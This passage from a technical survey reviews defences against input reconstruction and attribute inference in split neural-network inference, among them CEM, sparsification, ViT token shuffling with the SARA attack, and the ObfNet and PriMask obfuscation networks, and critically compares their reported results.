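Making this small pushes the reconstruction away from the true picture and towards the random one. InfoScissors brought SSIM below 0.2 on CIFAR-10 with only the network's first convolution layer on the device, while accuracy fell by less than two points. That SSIM is close to the 0.14 that Hoefler and colleagues measured for an attacker with no information.

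The method of Xia and colleagues, conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), needs no simulated attacker and can be added to other defences. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the input that remains once someone has seen the features. The program sorts the features of the training pictures into clusters, roughly three per category, and the device adds a little random noise to what it sends. The extra loss is

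$$L_C=\sum_j \pi_j\left(-\log\pi_j+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_j+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right)$$

where π_j is the share of pictures in cluster j, Σ_j describes how widely the features spread within the cluster and Σ_p describes the noise. Training makes the clusters tight, so that the noise covers the differences between pictures in the same cluster.

In most of the tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.025. If a single feature value varies within a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.25, the ratio in the formula is 101 and the second term is about 2.3. If training shrinks the variation to 0.025, the ratio is 2 and the term falls to 0.35. The server can still tell the clusters apart if their centres are far apart, but it can no longer learn much from the value about which picture in the cluster the device processed.

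Xia and colleagues also provide the fairest comparison of the methods so far. They trained a VGG11 network with each method, with two convolution layers on the device, and then trained a new decoder to attack each version. The attacker knew the weights of the layers on the device and had all 50,000 training pictures. The table shows results on new CIFAR-10 pictures. The basic defence, which all the others include, is a narrow layer that passes only eight channels. ResSFL is an earlier adversarial training method, from 2022.

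| Defence | Accuracy | MSE | SSIM | Accuracy with CEM | MSE with CEM | SSIM with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer only | 90.9% | 0.0041 | 0.863 | 90.7% | 0.0058 | 0.813 |
| NoPeek | 89.5% | 0.0082 | 0.779 | 89.8% | 0.0093 | 0.757 |
| NoPeek and noise | 87.2% | 0.0159 | 0.664 | 87.1% | 0.0174 | 0.643 |
| ResSFL | 89.7% | 0.0240 | 0.595 | 90.1% | 0.0251 | 0.571 |
| PATROL | 89.6% | 0.0293 | 0.537 | 89.7% | 0.0335 | 0.506 |
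| Adversarial training and noise | 87.8% | 0.0336 | 0.501 | 87.6% | 0.0355 | 0.484 |

Without any defence, accuracy was 91.9% and the MSE was 0.0014. The methods that train against a simulated attacker clearly did best, with PATROL raising the MSE about twentyfold while lowering accuracy by 2.3 points. CEM improved every method a little with almost no loss of accuracy. But every SSIM in the table was well above 0.3, the threshold below which He and colleagues called a reconstruction unrecognisable. Despite its convincing sample pictures in 2020, NoPeek left an SSIM of 0.779.

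Faces were harder to protect. On FaceScrub, where the task is to recognise the person, accuracy fell from 86.7% without a defence to 80.3% with adversarial training, noise and CEM, and the MSE rose from 0.0011 to 0.0211. Xia and colleagues suggest that facial detail and identity are too closely linked. A mask cannot remove the features that distinguish one face from another if the server's answer depends on them.

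InfoDecom, the 2026 method, tackles devices that can run only one convolution layer. It first deletes the coarse light-and-dark patterns that people rely on to recognise a picture. Then it trains the client part with a loss that pulls the features of different pictures towards each other:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_i\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$$

Here z_i denotes the features of picture i, z_j those of a randomly chosen picture, and N the number of pictures. Finally, the device adds noise of a calculated strength. With its standard settings, InfoDecom reached 73.3% accuracy and an MSE of 0.0843 on CIFAR-10.

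On the table's scale, that error of 0.0843 is roughly 0.021, because Deng and colleagues rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, which multiplies every squared error by four. PATROL's error in the table is higher and its accuracy is far better, though it used a different network with one more layer on the device. The training term adds little to InfoDecom. Removing it raised accuracy to 74.5% and lowered the MSE only from 0.0843 to 0.0835. Deleting the coarse patterns matters much more, because without that step the device needs stronger noise and accuracy drops to 62.7%.

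### Private facts that nobody named

A mask can also target one attribute. *Efficient and Privacy-preserving Smart Edge for Hierarchical Vision Systems* (Pad, Sepehri and Maamari) describes PriPHiT, which trains a device to detect smiles while removing signs of gender. A small classifier attached to the device's own layers supplies the training signal, so the device needs no feedback from the server. Accuracy stayed within 3%, and faces reconstructed from the features showed a mixed-up gender. But the loss contains no term for age or ethnicity, so signs of these disappear only if they happen to depend on the same details as gender.

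Higgins and colleagues tested their defence with both known and unknown attributes. The defence is an add-on for the device that leaves the client and server parts unchanged. It uses heat maps showing which regions of a picture a classifier uses. If the designer knows what the attacker wants, the defence blurs or blacks out regions that the attacker's classifier uses and the server's does not. Otherwise, it covers everything the server's classifier does not use. A small network then learns to turn the features of the original picture into those of the covered one.

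The server again looked for lipstick and the attacker for hats. Half the test pictures showed each attribute, so guessing gives 50%.

| Network and split | What the add-on covers | Server before | Server after | Attacker before | Attacker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 4th convolution layer | Attacker's regions, blurred | 87% | 86% | 90% | 89% |
| ResNet-50, 8th block | Attacker's regions, blacked out | 84% | 85% | 73% | 50% |
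| VGG16, 4th convolution layer | All the server does not use, blacked out | 89% | 50% | 94% | 50% |

The second row is one of their best results, and other settings gave much weaker ones. In the last row, the designer did not know the attribute, and the add-on prevented both the server and the attacker from doing their tasks. Even regions that seem irrelevant evidently give the server some context.

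Reconstructions degraded far more. With the first row's split and the same kind of blurring, a shallower version of the add-on cut a multi-scale form of SSIM from 0.80 to 0.18. By that measure little of the picture remained, though the test used only one photograph and a pixel search. However, the attacker in the table could still detect hats almost as well as before.

### An attacker trained after the mask

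Once the mask is fixed, a company that has the client part can train a new attacker on it, using any network and taking as long as it wants. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a strong adversary can always retrain on protected features.

Training a new attacker does not always defeat a mask. Liu, Du and colleagues assumed from the start that attackers would have the encoder. They trained separate attackers of several designs on the features PAN produced after training, and these did about as well as the attackers simulated during PAN's training. However, the new attackers were also fairly simple decoders and classifiers, much like the simulated ones.

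Xia and colleagues also trained the same decoder as a GAN, which can help it recover noticeably more. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the SSIM rose from 0.478 to 0.634 for PATROL and from 0.521 to 0.691 for adversarial training with noise. The GAN version also trained for three times as long, which may explain part of the gain, but a real attacker could also train for longer.

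Protection also varied with the dataset. Against ResSFL, the ordinary decoder reached an SSIM of 0.595 on CIFAR-10 but 0.866 on CIFAR-100, so testing only on CIFAR-10 would have badly overestimated the mask's protection.

Some of the best published scores were measured against weak attackers. In the main tests of InfoScissors, the attacking server had only 40 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. Duan and colleagues report that the defence also worked when the server had more pictures, and against an attacker that had the client part's weights. But the attacker with the weights used a pixel search, which Qiu and colleagues found weaker than a trained decoder.

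In PATROL's evaluation, knowing the weights helped the attacker when there was no defence, raising SSIM from 0.43 to 0.53. With PATROL, the attacker who knew the weights scored 0.30, while the one who did not scored 0.37. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and use the other attack, so the real leak is at least 0.37. The lower score mainly reflects a poor white-box attack, although Ding and colleagues take the results as evidence that the defence works against both attackers. None of these evaluations used an attack with a large pretrained image generator, such as FIA-Flow.

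## What can the device delete or reorder before sending?

A designer who trains a mask to hide gender has to know in advance that gender needs hiding and label the training pictures for it. Samragh and colleagues avoid this by having the device work out which details won't affect the output of the server's next layer. The device can then delete those details, whatever private facts they reveal. Other methods don't need this calculation, because the device sends only its largest features or sends the pieces of a picture in random order.

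### Deleting what the next layer ignores

Suppose the server's next layer only adds two numbers. If the device sends (3, 1), the server gets 4. It would also get 4 from (2, 2), so the device can send that instead without changing the final answer. The server then can't determine whether the original features were (3, 1), (1, 3) or (0, 4).

The device has removed (1, −1), the difference between (3, 1) and (2, 2). Because 1 and −1 add up to zero, removing them doesn't change the layer's result. A layer's null space is the set of all inputs that it turns into zero. Any set of features is the sum of a part in the null space and a part that the layer uses, and Samragh and colleagues send only the second part.

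Real layers have far more inputs, but the principle is the same. Fully connected and convolution layers multiply the features z by a table of weights W. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on that pass through the layer without mixing, and rewrites the features as

$$z=\alpha_1v_1+\alpha_2v_2+\dots+\alpha_nv_n$$

Each coefficient α_k is the amount of z along direction k. The layer multiplies this amount by a fixed strength s_k. Where s_k is zero, the direction belongs to the null space and the device can set α_k to zero. A layer with n inputs and only m outputs has at least n − m such directions. One layer in Samragh and colleagues' test network turns 128 numbers into 64, so a device that splits the network just before this layer can delete at least half the directions. A layer with more outputs than inputs may have no null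 space, in which case the device can't delete any directions.

This hides no more than moving the split point past the same multiplication, because the server can compute either message from the other. A server that receives (2, 2) can add the numbers to get 4, and a server that receives 4 can halve it to get (2, 2). For a larger layer, the server can separate the layer's output into directions and divide by the strengths to recover every α_k that the device kept.

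Exact removal doesn't save the device any work either. By Samragh and colleagues' count, computing one coefficient takes 1/m of the layer's computation, so computing all m takes as much as running the layer. If the device ran the layer instead, it could also apply the activation function that follows, which may discard a little more information.

A patent application on the same idea, *Private Split Client-Server Inferencing* (2022), describes two variations. In one, the device adds random noise within the null space instead of deleting anything. The device can prepare this noise while idle, and the server's next layer cancels it out. If the server filters out the noise itself, it is left with only the part of the features that the layer uses. In the other variation, the company retrains the client part with a penalty on the share of the features' squared size that falls in the null space.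 This leaves the device little to remove, but an attacker can amplify even a small remainder and may learn something from it.

### Deleting weak directions as well

To hide more than a later split would, the device has to delete directions that the layer does use, starting with those that matter least. If it changes each coefficient from α_k to α′_k, the layer's output moves by a distance of

$$\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2(\alpha_k-\alpha'_k)^2}$$

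For example, suppose a layer has three directions with strengths 10, 2 and 1, and the features have one unit along each. The output has length √105, or about 10.2. If the device drops the two numbers for the weaker directions and keeps the third, the output moves by √5, or about 2.2, which is roughly a fifth of its original length.

Samragh and colleagues prove that deleting the weakest directions first, until the error reaches a chosen limit, is the best strategy if the coefficients are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An ordinary network's features don't meet these conditions, so the researchers add terms to the training loss that bring the features closer to meeting them. During training they also delete varying amounts from different layers, so that the rest of the network learns to work with what remains. A company therefore has to plan for this mask when it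 trains the model.

Once the service is running, the company publishes how much each level of deletion reduces accuracy, and the user chooses a level. The device computes and sends only the coefficients it keeps. If it keeps few, this takes much less computation than running the server's next layer and also reduces the upload.

The tests used a small network with three convolution layers and three fully connected ones. The server read handwritten digits while an attacker tried to identify which of 100 people had written them. In the face tests, the server recognised gender while the attacker tried to infer race or identity, or the server detected smiles while the attacker tried to infer six other attributes. The attacker knew both parts of the model and the deletion settings, and used the altered features to train a classifier with the same design as the server's part.

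Exact removal lowered the attacker's accuracy at every split point, much as moving the split slightly deeper would. Deleting weak directions lowered it further while reducing task accuracy by at most 1%. In most comparisons, the method also gave a better trade-off than feature pruning or adversarial training, even though adversarial training used knowledge of which attribute to hide.

The benefit of not having to name the attributes to hide is clearest in the smile test. When the device ran the three convolution layers and sent a single coefficient, the attacker became much worse at detecting gender, makeup and lipstick. Adversarial training against gender hid gender but left makeup and lipstick detectable. Neither method hid high cheekbones or an open mouth well, because people who smile tend to have both.

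Detecting a smile is unusually easy because the answer is yes or no. One well-chosen number can contain nearly everything the server needs, and that number is almost the answer itself. A server that has to distinguish hundreds of objects or people needs many more coefficients, which give an attacker more to use. Samragh and colleagues also tested only attribute inference, not how well an attacker could reconstruct the pictures.

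### Sending only the largest features

Sparsification is a cruder form of deletion. The device keeps the largest few per cent of its features, sets the rest to zero and sends only those it kept. This requires no knowledge of the server's weights and greatly reduces the upload. Several researchers have suggested that it also improves privacy, because the server receives far fewer numbers.

Hoefler and colleagues tested that suggestion in August 2026. A sparse message contains the values of the features the device kept and their positions, which identify those features. The server needs the positions to put the values back in the right places. Earlier privacy studies mostly examined the values and treated the positions as harmless.

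Their main test used TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories. A ResNet-18 split after its second group of layers produced 8,192 features per picture, and the device kept the largest 409, or 5%. The attacker trained a decoder on similar pictures. The cost of sending the features, in bits per original feature, is

$$R=H_2(\rho)+\rho b$$

Here ρ is the share of features that the device keeps and b the number of bits per value. H₂(ρ) is the cost of listing the positions:

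$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

With ρ = 0.05 and 16-bit values, the positions take 0.29 bits per feature and the values take 0.80, for a total of about 1.09, whereas sending everything needs 16 bits per feature. The message for one picture shrinks by 93%, from 16,384 bytes to about 1,110.

| What the device sends | Bits per feature | Server's accuracy | SSIM of reconstruction |
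|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16 | 53.1% | 0.559 |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 1.09 | 52.2% | 0.435 |
| Positions of the largest 5%, no values | 0.29 | 49.8% | 0.428 |
| Values of the largest 5% at random positions | 1.09 | 16.2% | 0.145 |
| Random positions, no values | 0.29 | 15.5% | 0.142 |

Deleting 95% of the features improved privacy, but the SSIM fell by only 22%, or 30% when measured from the floor of 0.142, the score of an attacker with no information. The server's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

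The attacker could reconstruct the picture almost as well without any of the values. Each feature stands for one kind of pattern in one place, so a list of the strongest features shows roughly which patterns are where. When Hoefler and colleagues kept the values but moved them to random positions, the reconstruction was no better than one made without any feature data. Attackers designed for unordered lists also failed when given the same values.

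The server's 15.5% accuracy in the last row is puzzling. If the message is unrelated to the picture, the server should do no better than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time with 200 categories. The SSIM scores do not depend on the server, so the cause of this discrepancy need not affect the comparison of reconstructions.

Further thinning did not stop the leak. When the device sent only the positions of the largest 2% of features, the message shrank to about 145 bytes, but the SSIM was still 0.349. About half of the original leak above the floor remained, in less than a hundredth of the data. The same result appeared at other split points and in three other image networks. It also held when the device had to keep the same number of features from every channel (the grid that records one kind of pattern), so that the choice of channels could not reveal anything.

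The attacker needs to know which pattern each position refers to and where in the picture it was. Scrambling the channels lowered the SSIM to 0.136, and scrambling the locations within each channel lowered it to 0.132. But the server needs the same information. If the device always keeps the same features, their positions reveal nothing about the picture, but the values leak information about it instead. In one test, keeping the same features gave 11% accuracy at 3.2 bits per feature, compared with 44% at 0.47 bits when the positions were chosen separately for each picture. A server retrained for the fixed choice might do better.

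Sparsification reduced re-identification of faces but did not prevent it. In Hoefler and colleagues' test on 48-by-48-pixel photographs, the top match was the right person 38.4% of the time when the device sent all the features, 24.9% when it sent only the largest 5%, and 24.5% when it sent only the positions of that 5%. With positions alone, the right person was among the top five matches in 49.5% of searches. The server's own accuracy was 75.0% with all the features, 74.0% with the largest 5%, and 63.0% with positions alone, so removing the values reduced the server's accuracy much more than the attacker's.

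The decoder might have produced some of those matches by memorising people in its training data. But when Hoefler and colleagues trained it only on other people, the right person still ranked first in 20.8% of searches based on positions alone, about 44 times the rate for random guessing, so the decoder had evidently recovered something about the individual face.

Earlier in the year, the same team had presented sparsity as part of a defence. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference*, Höfler, Müller and Samek (2026) train a small network to produce sparse features, then add noise through two channels with an adjustable privacy budget. They report high accuracy with up to 97% of the features at zero, and better resistance to reconstruction than earlier defences. The August results do not contradict this, because they concern sparse features without such noise. They do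 suggest that the noise must hide the positions as well as the values, and that it must provide most of the protection.

Other ways of shrinking the features have a similar weakness. Perera and colleagues tested their attack on features that the device had either partly deleted with a defence called DISCO or heavily compressed with JPEG, the common image format. Neither treatment lowered the network's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Their attack still outperformed older ones, and its lead over the best competitor in image realism grew, especially after JPEG compression. They think this lead grew because the generator has to supply more of the picture when the features contain less. The realism of these images is therefore weak evidence about how much private detail survived.

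### Shuffling the pieces of a picture

Vision transformers allow a kind of mask that does not change the server's answer. ViT-B/16 divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of 768 numbers. At the start, the network adds a learned pattern of numbers, called the position embedding, to each token to mark its place in the grid.

After that, the order of the tokens no longer matters. Each block of the network compares every token with every other and applies the same weights to all of them, so shuffling a block's inputs only shuffles its outputs. The network computes its answer from one extra token, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. The device can therefore randomly shuffle the patch tokens anew for each picture without telling the server their order.

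An ordinary decoder reconstructs images poorly from shuffled tokens. It places the tokens in a 14-by-14 grid in the order they arrive and combines neighbours with convolution layers, but after shuffling, neighbouring tokens no longer come from neighbouring parts of the image. In ImageNet tests published by Leggio and colleagues in September 2026, shuffling lowered the average SSIM across 11 split points from 0.700 to 0.246.

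That drop gives a false impression of privacy, because each token still contains traces of its position embedding. *DRAG* (2025), an earlier attack, used a small classifier to guess where each token came from. At the twelfth layer of an image network from the CLIP family, the classifier guessed exactly right for 21.4% of tokens, versus about 0.5% by chance. Its guesses were off by an average of 2.34 horizontal and vertical steps on the grid.

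Leggio and colleagues built a stronger attack, the Spatially Aligned Reconstruction Attack (SARA). It works in three steps:

1. **Put the tokens back in order.** A small transformer reads all the tokens together and gives each one a probability for every place in the grid. The attacker trains it by running their own pictures through the client part and shuffling the tokens, so they know the right answers. Each token goes to its most likely place. If two tokens claim the same place, the more certain one gets it.
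2. **Fill the gaps.** A second network estimates the tokens for any empty places from the tokens around them. The attacker trains it by deleting tokens at random and asking the network to restore them.
3. **Decode the picture.** An ordinary decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

Reading the tokens together is important at deeper split points. A linear classifier that reads tokens one at a time is almost perfect in the early layers but gets much worse later, while the transformer remains accurate throughout. With the transformer, SARA reconstructed images from shuffled tokens about as well as from tokens in their original order. Shuffling alone therefore gave almost no protection against this attacker, though the attacker had a quarter of ImageNet's training images to learn from.

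Leggio and colleagues also attacked MAE-B/16, a network with the same structure that was trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Reconstructions from its deeper layers were hardly worse, probably because that training favors keeping the information needed to redraw the picture. A network's pretraining may therefore matter as much as the number of layers on the device.

### Dropping and merging tokens

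Dropping tokens destroys information, unlike shuffling them. If the device starts with 196 patch tokens and drops 40 after each of four blocks, 36 remain, so with the class token it sends 37 tokens instead of 197. It can also merge similar tokens into one. Researchers developed both techniques to save computation and data, and privacy is a possible side benefit.

To choose r, Leggio and colleagues combine accuracy and privacy in one number, the Privacy–Utility Reconstruction Index (PURI). Utility U is the accuracy as a share of the original network's accuracy. Privacy P is the average proportional fall in three image scores, SSIM, PSNR and a related measure called FSIM, compared with an ordinary decoder attacking unaltered tokens at the same split point. PURI is their weighted harmonic mean:

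$$\mathrm{PURI}=\frac{UP}{\lambda P+(1-\lambda)U}$$

They set λ to 0.7, which gives utility more weight. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, U is 0.95. If the attacker's three scores fall by a third on average, P is 0.33 and PURI is about 0.61. If a mask doesn't lower the attacker's scores, its PURI is zero regardless of accuracy.

With the r that gave the highest PURI at each split point, accuracy stayed close to the original. For ViT-B/16, dropping or merging tokens made SARA's reconstructions substantially worse only at the later split points. For MAE-B/16, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth, even though the device sent only about a fifth to a third of the tokens. Neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other, and SARA's second step can fill many of the gaps. Random dropping and merging gave similar results, although image scores would not show whether the lost patches contained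 a face or sky.

In one of these settings, SARA's results may understate the leak. When the device ran ten blocks of ViT-B/16 and merged 20 tokens after each, no patch tokens remained, and it sent only the class token. SARA does not use that token, so it had no input. A different attacker could train a decoder on the class token, which still contains information about the picture.

### Removing the position marks

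Since position embeddings let an attacker undo the shuffling, Leggio and colleagues propose removing them from the client part. This would normally disrupt the server part, which relies on position information in the tokens. They therefore retrain the device's blocks, one at a time, until the whole network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. The retraining needs pictures but no labels. The server part stays unchanged, so the company can use it for both protected and unprotected devices.

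Combining this defence with shuffling kept the SSIM below 0.4 at every split point of ViT-B/16, even when SARA was retrained to attack it, for a small loss of accuracy. MAE-B/16 was harder to protect because its deeper blocks preserve the picture's layout even without position embeddings. Leggio and colleagues therefore tried an adversarial version, which also trains the device's blocks against a simulated position classifier.

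| Network | Blocks on device | SSIM, basic defence | SSIM, adversarial version | Accuracy, basic defence | Accuracy, adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 0.355 | 0.211 | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| MAE-B/16 | 4 | 0.419 | 0.373 | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| MAE-B/16 | 8 | 0.501 | 0.377 | 72.0% | 71.0% |

On ViT-B/16, the extra protection lowers accuracy by 8.7 percentage points with four blocks on the device and by 12.9 with eight. On MAE-B/16, it lowers accuracy by at most about one point and helps most where the basic defence is weakest. The adversarial training was unstable with ten blocks on the device, and Leggio and colleagues recommend the basic version for general use.

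Dropping or merging tokens strengthens the basic defence. Together, they kept the SSIM below 0.4 at every tested depth of both networks, and the device could keep many more tokens than before. With four blocks of ViT-B/16, for example, the best setting for random dropping left 157 tokens instead of 37.

PURI is a poor guide to where to split a defended network. With the basic defence and shuffling, ViT-B/16 scored 0.715 when split after two blocks and 0.579 after eight. Yet the later split was better on both SSIM (0.355 against 0.370, where lower is better) and accuracy (81.3% against 78.3%). The score falls because P measures improvement over an undefended network split at the same point, and the undefended network already leaks less after eight blocks.

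SSIM may also make this defence look stronger than it is. Without position embeddings, each token may still describe its own patch well, but the attacker has to infer from the contents where the patch belongs. A reconstruction with every patch intact but many in the wrong place would score poorly on SSIM. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is too small to show most faces, but it could contain a few characters of text or a logo that an attacker could recognise without knowing where in the picture the patch belongs.

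## Can a secret network on the device protect inputs to an unchanged remote model?

Most of the masks described so far require the company to train its model to work with the mask, and the company then knows which layers run on the device. Another kind of mask leaves the remote model unchanged. The device runs a small extra network g, whose output has the same size and shape as its input, and sends g(x) instead of the photograph or recording x. The server feeds g(x) into its complete model f as if it were ordinary input. Training adjusts g until f(g(x)) gives the right answer.

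The server does nothing differently, so old devices without a mask can use the same service, and a phone with a low battery can skip the mask. If every device has a different g and keeps it secret, the server also lacks the weights and query access that the strongest attacks on features need.

### Masks made by the server

Xu, Zheng and colleagues built masks of this kind, which they called ObfNets, in *Lightweight and Unobtrusive Data Obfuscation at IoT Edge for Remote Inference* (2019). The server attaches an untrained mask to its trained model and trains the pair on the model's original training data. The errors pass back through the model to the mask, but only the mask's weights change. The server makes more masks by repeating this from other random starting weights. It sends each device its own set, and the device picks among them at random.

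This training does not reward hiding the input. The masked data looks strange mainly because the mask starts from random weights and nothing in the training pushes it to reproduce the picture. Some masks also have a narrow middle layer. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, one version compresses the 784 pixel values into 16 numbers and expands those back to 784. This takes 25,888 weights, compared with 615,440 for a single layer that connects every input to every output. The compression also destroys information, since all 784 numbers the server receives depend only on those 16.

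Xu and colleagues tested privacy by asking ten students to identify spoken digits. The students recognised all ten original recordings, but got only 4 to 7% right when the same digits were masked by four different ObfNets. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers themselves looked at masked pictures of digits and sign-language gestures and could not make anything out.

A server can use software to find information in masked inputs that people cannot hear or see. Its model recognised 98 to 99% of masked recordings that the students could not make out, so the digit was still in the data. The masked gestures also looked alike, with every picture from one mask showing a dark hole in the middle and a greenish ring around it. Xu and colleagues explain that the mask's many weights determine most of the pattern, and the input changes it only slightly. A program can subtract this shared pattern and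 examine what is left.

Masking reduced accuracy slightly. For speech, average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.15 percentage points from 99.5%, depending on the design of the mask and the model. With the server's convolutional models, accuracy fell by at most 1.43 points from 99.35% for digits and by 0.12 to 2.81 points from 99.82% for sign language. Xu and colleagues describe the drops as generally within 1%, which fits the speech results better than the sign-language results.

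The main objection is that the server makes the masks, so it can train a decoder for each one. Choosing at random among several masks adds little protection, because the server can try all its decoders, and a pattern like the green ring may reveal which mask the device used. An attacker rarely needs to recover the exact input, which Xu and colleagues argue is virtually impossible because ReLU gives the same output for many inputs. They did not train an attack model to test how much it could recover. They also present the different masks as protection against collusion, but the server already has every mask and does not need a colluding device.

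### PriMask and the trusted third party

Jiang and colleagues showed that a server could use a device's mask to identify people. In their test on phone motion data, an attacker who had the mask picked the right person out of 30 in 63% of cases. Their system, PriMask, therefore relies on a third party, trusted by both the users and the server, to make the masks. The third party doesn't share the masks with the server and has no access to the server's model.

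The third party and the server can still train masks together. The third party masks a batch of examples and sends it to the server. The server runs its model on the batch, compares the results with the correct answers, and returns gradients, which measure how a small change to each masked number would affect the error. The third party uses these gradients to improve the masks.

Training a separate mask for every user this way would be slow. PriMask instead trains a generator, a larger network that takes a list of random numbers z and outputs all the weights of a mask. A new z gives a new mask within about two seconds at most. But masks from one generator may be similar enough for a decoder trained on one to work on another, so Jiang and colleagues added simulated attackers. They call the method split adversarial learning. For each batch of data, the third party does the following:

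1. **Improve accuracy.** It generates M masks, sends the masked data to the server, and updates the generator to reduce the server's average error, J₁.
2. **Train the attackers.** It generates M fresh masks and trains a separate attacker on each. Depending on the aim, the attackers reconstruct the input or infer an attribute.
3. **Balance the two.** It updates the generator again, this time to minimise

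$$J_1-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}J_{2,m}$$

J₂,ₘ is the attacker's error on mask m. The loss subtracts this error, as in the Privacy Adversarial Network (PAN), and setting λ to zero removes the adversarial part.

The exchange may itself help a curious server. The server needs the batch's labels to compute the error, so it can probably work out which examples the batch contains. It then has those examples in both masked and unmasked form, for many masks from the same generator that users will later use. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the server could reconstruct the generator from what it receives.

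It is also unclear who should serve as the third party. Jiang and colleagues suggest a large cloud company that vouches for small businesses renting its servers. Such a company would both hold the masks and run the machines that receive the masked data. They add that the third party might earn money from the service provider, which would create a conflict of interest because the third party is meant to protect users from that provider.

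### Results on four tasks

Besides handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues tried PriMask on three kinds of sensor data. In the activity task, the server uses data from a phone worn at the waist to recognise which of six activities a person is doing, while the attacker tries to identify the person. In the environment task, wearable sensors record light, noise, air pressure and temperature. The server estimates how uncomfortable the surroundings are, and the attacker tries to infer which of ten city zones the wearer is in. The driver task has the same two aims as PAN's test on photographs of drivers.

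In the table, a plain mask is one trained without simulated attackers. The attacker has the mask of one colluding device and uses it against the other devices.

| Task | Server, no mask | Server, plain mask | Server, adversarial mask | Attacker, no mask | Attacker, plain mask | Attacker, adversarial mask | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 97.2% | 94.5% | – | – | – | – |
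| Activity | 92.5% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 84% | 28.3% | 17% | 3.3% |
| Environment | 99.2% | 98.3% | 80.1% | 42% | 14.2% | 11% | 10% |
| Drivers | 98.5% | 93.4% | – | 99.2% | 14.8% | – | 3.8% |

One sentence in the paper swaps the 28.3% and 17% figures, but according to the surrounding text, adversarial training made the attacker less successful.

Plain masks accounted for most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy. In the environment task, adding adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy by only three more points but lowered the server's by 18, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to an aggressive setting of λ. They did not use adversarial training for the drivers.

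The attacker's 14.8% accuracy at identifying drivers depends on the mask staying secret. On data from the colluding device, whose mask the attacker had, the same kind of attacker identified the driver in 84.4% of cases. The mask reduces 57,600 pixels to 120 numbers, but those numbers evidently still contain enough information to identify the driver in most cases.

Masks from the same generator also vary in quality. Among 100,000 masks for the activity task, the server's accuracy ranged from 52% to 90%, although fewer than 2% of the masks gave less than 80%. The third party can test each new mask with the server on 100 examples and replace the bad ones. But if the server has the unmasked examples, this test gives it 100 matched pairs for the mask that a user is about to receive.

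### How much do colluding devices give away?

Jiang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 devices in the activity task and had a growing number of them give their masks to an attacker. The attacker ran its training data through all of these masks and trained one classifier on the results. The attacker's average success against the remaining users rose until about ten devices colluded, then stayed near 20%, even with 800. With one colluding device, four classifier designs did about equally well.

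Some pairs of users are less well protected than the average. Jiang and colleagues call two masks conflicting if an attacker who has one can identify people from inputs protected by the other more than 58% of the time, and they found that about 1% of pairs conflict. At that rate, each user's mask in a service with 1,000 users would conflict with about ten others, although an attacker may not know which ten.

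The third party could compare every new mask with all the earlier ones and discard it if it conflicts with any. If n masks are already in use and a share p of pairs conflict, the expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^n}$$

With p = 0.01, this is 2.7 attempts after 100 masks but about 23,000 after 1,000. At 2.3 milliseconds per mask, a limit of one minute allows 1,011 devices, counting only the time to generate the masks, not to test them. The validated protection is also modest, since 58% is not far below the 84% that the attacker gets without a mask.

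These tests leave out some advantages a real server would have. Each user keeps the same mask, so the server can collect thousands of messages made with it. If the user sometimes switches the mask off, the server also receives unmasked data. For example, if a phone on a dashboard skips the mask for one photograph, that photograph will closely resemble the masked ones taken just before and after it. Even a few such pairs might help an attacker adapt a decoder to that user's mask.

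### Reconstruction errors that are too large

Jiang and colleagues report the MSE of reconstruction attacks, and several of their figures are suspiciously high. The driver photographs have pixel values from 0 to 255, so an attacker who ignored the message and submitted a plain grey picture, with every pixel at 127.5, would be off by at most 127.5 on any pixel. The MSE would then be at most 127.5², or about 16,256. The reported attacks on non-colluding drivers all did worse than this, with MSEs between 16,429 and 556,000.

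The average error was 75,484. The error between two pictures with valid pixel values cannot exceed 255², or 65,025, so some of the attacker's pictures must have contained values outside the valid range. Moving those values back into range would have reduced the error.

Unless the scale differs from the one stated, these figures show that the attacker's decoder, trained for one mask, failed on another. This is some evidence that the masks differ, but it does not establish that the pictures are private, because a better decoder might succeed. When a device colluded, the attacker had the right mask and still scored 14,069, not much better than the worst possible score for a plain grey image. Yet a classifier could identify the driver from the same kind of masked data 84.4% of the time, so the decoder clearly missed a lot of the information in it.

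The digits raise the same problem. Their pixels run from 0 to 1, so guessing a plain mid-grey image gives an error of at most 0.25. The attack did worse than that even on the colluding device, where the attacker had the right mask and the error was 0.71. On the other devices, the error was 0.76 to 1.25 with plain masks and 1.77 to 2,630 with adversarial ones.

However, Jiang and colleagues also show digits that were partly reconstructed by an attacker who had the mask, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.71. They may have measured the errors on pixels rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, as is common in training. A flat guess would then score about 1, so 0.71 would be a partial success for the attacker, though the scores against adversarial masks would still be failures. In a comparison on digits, the median error was 1.77 for PriMask and 0.50 for PAN. Jiang and colleagues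 conclude that PAN protects less, but 1.77 is worse than a flat guess on either scale, so the size of the gap means little.

The motion data gives somewhat better evidence. With the right mask, the attacker's error was only 0.02, so this decoder worked. In the example shown, a decoder trained on one device's plain mask still put the peaks of another user's movements at the right times. With adversarial masks, the reconstructed peaks no longer matched the real ones.

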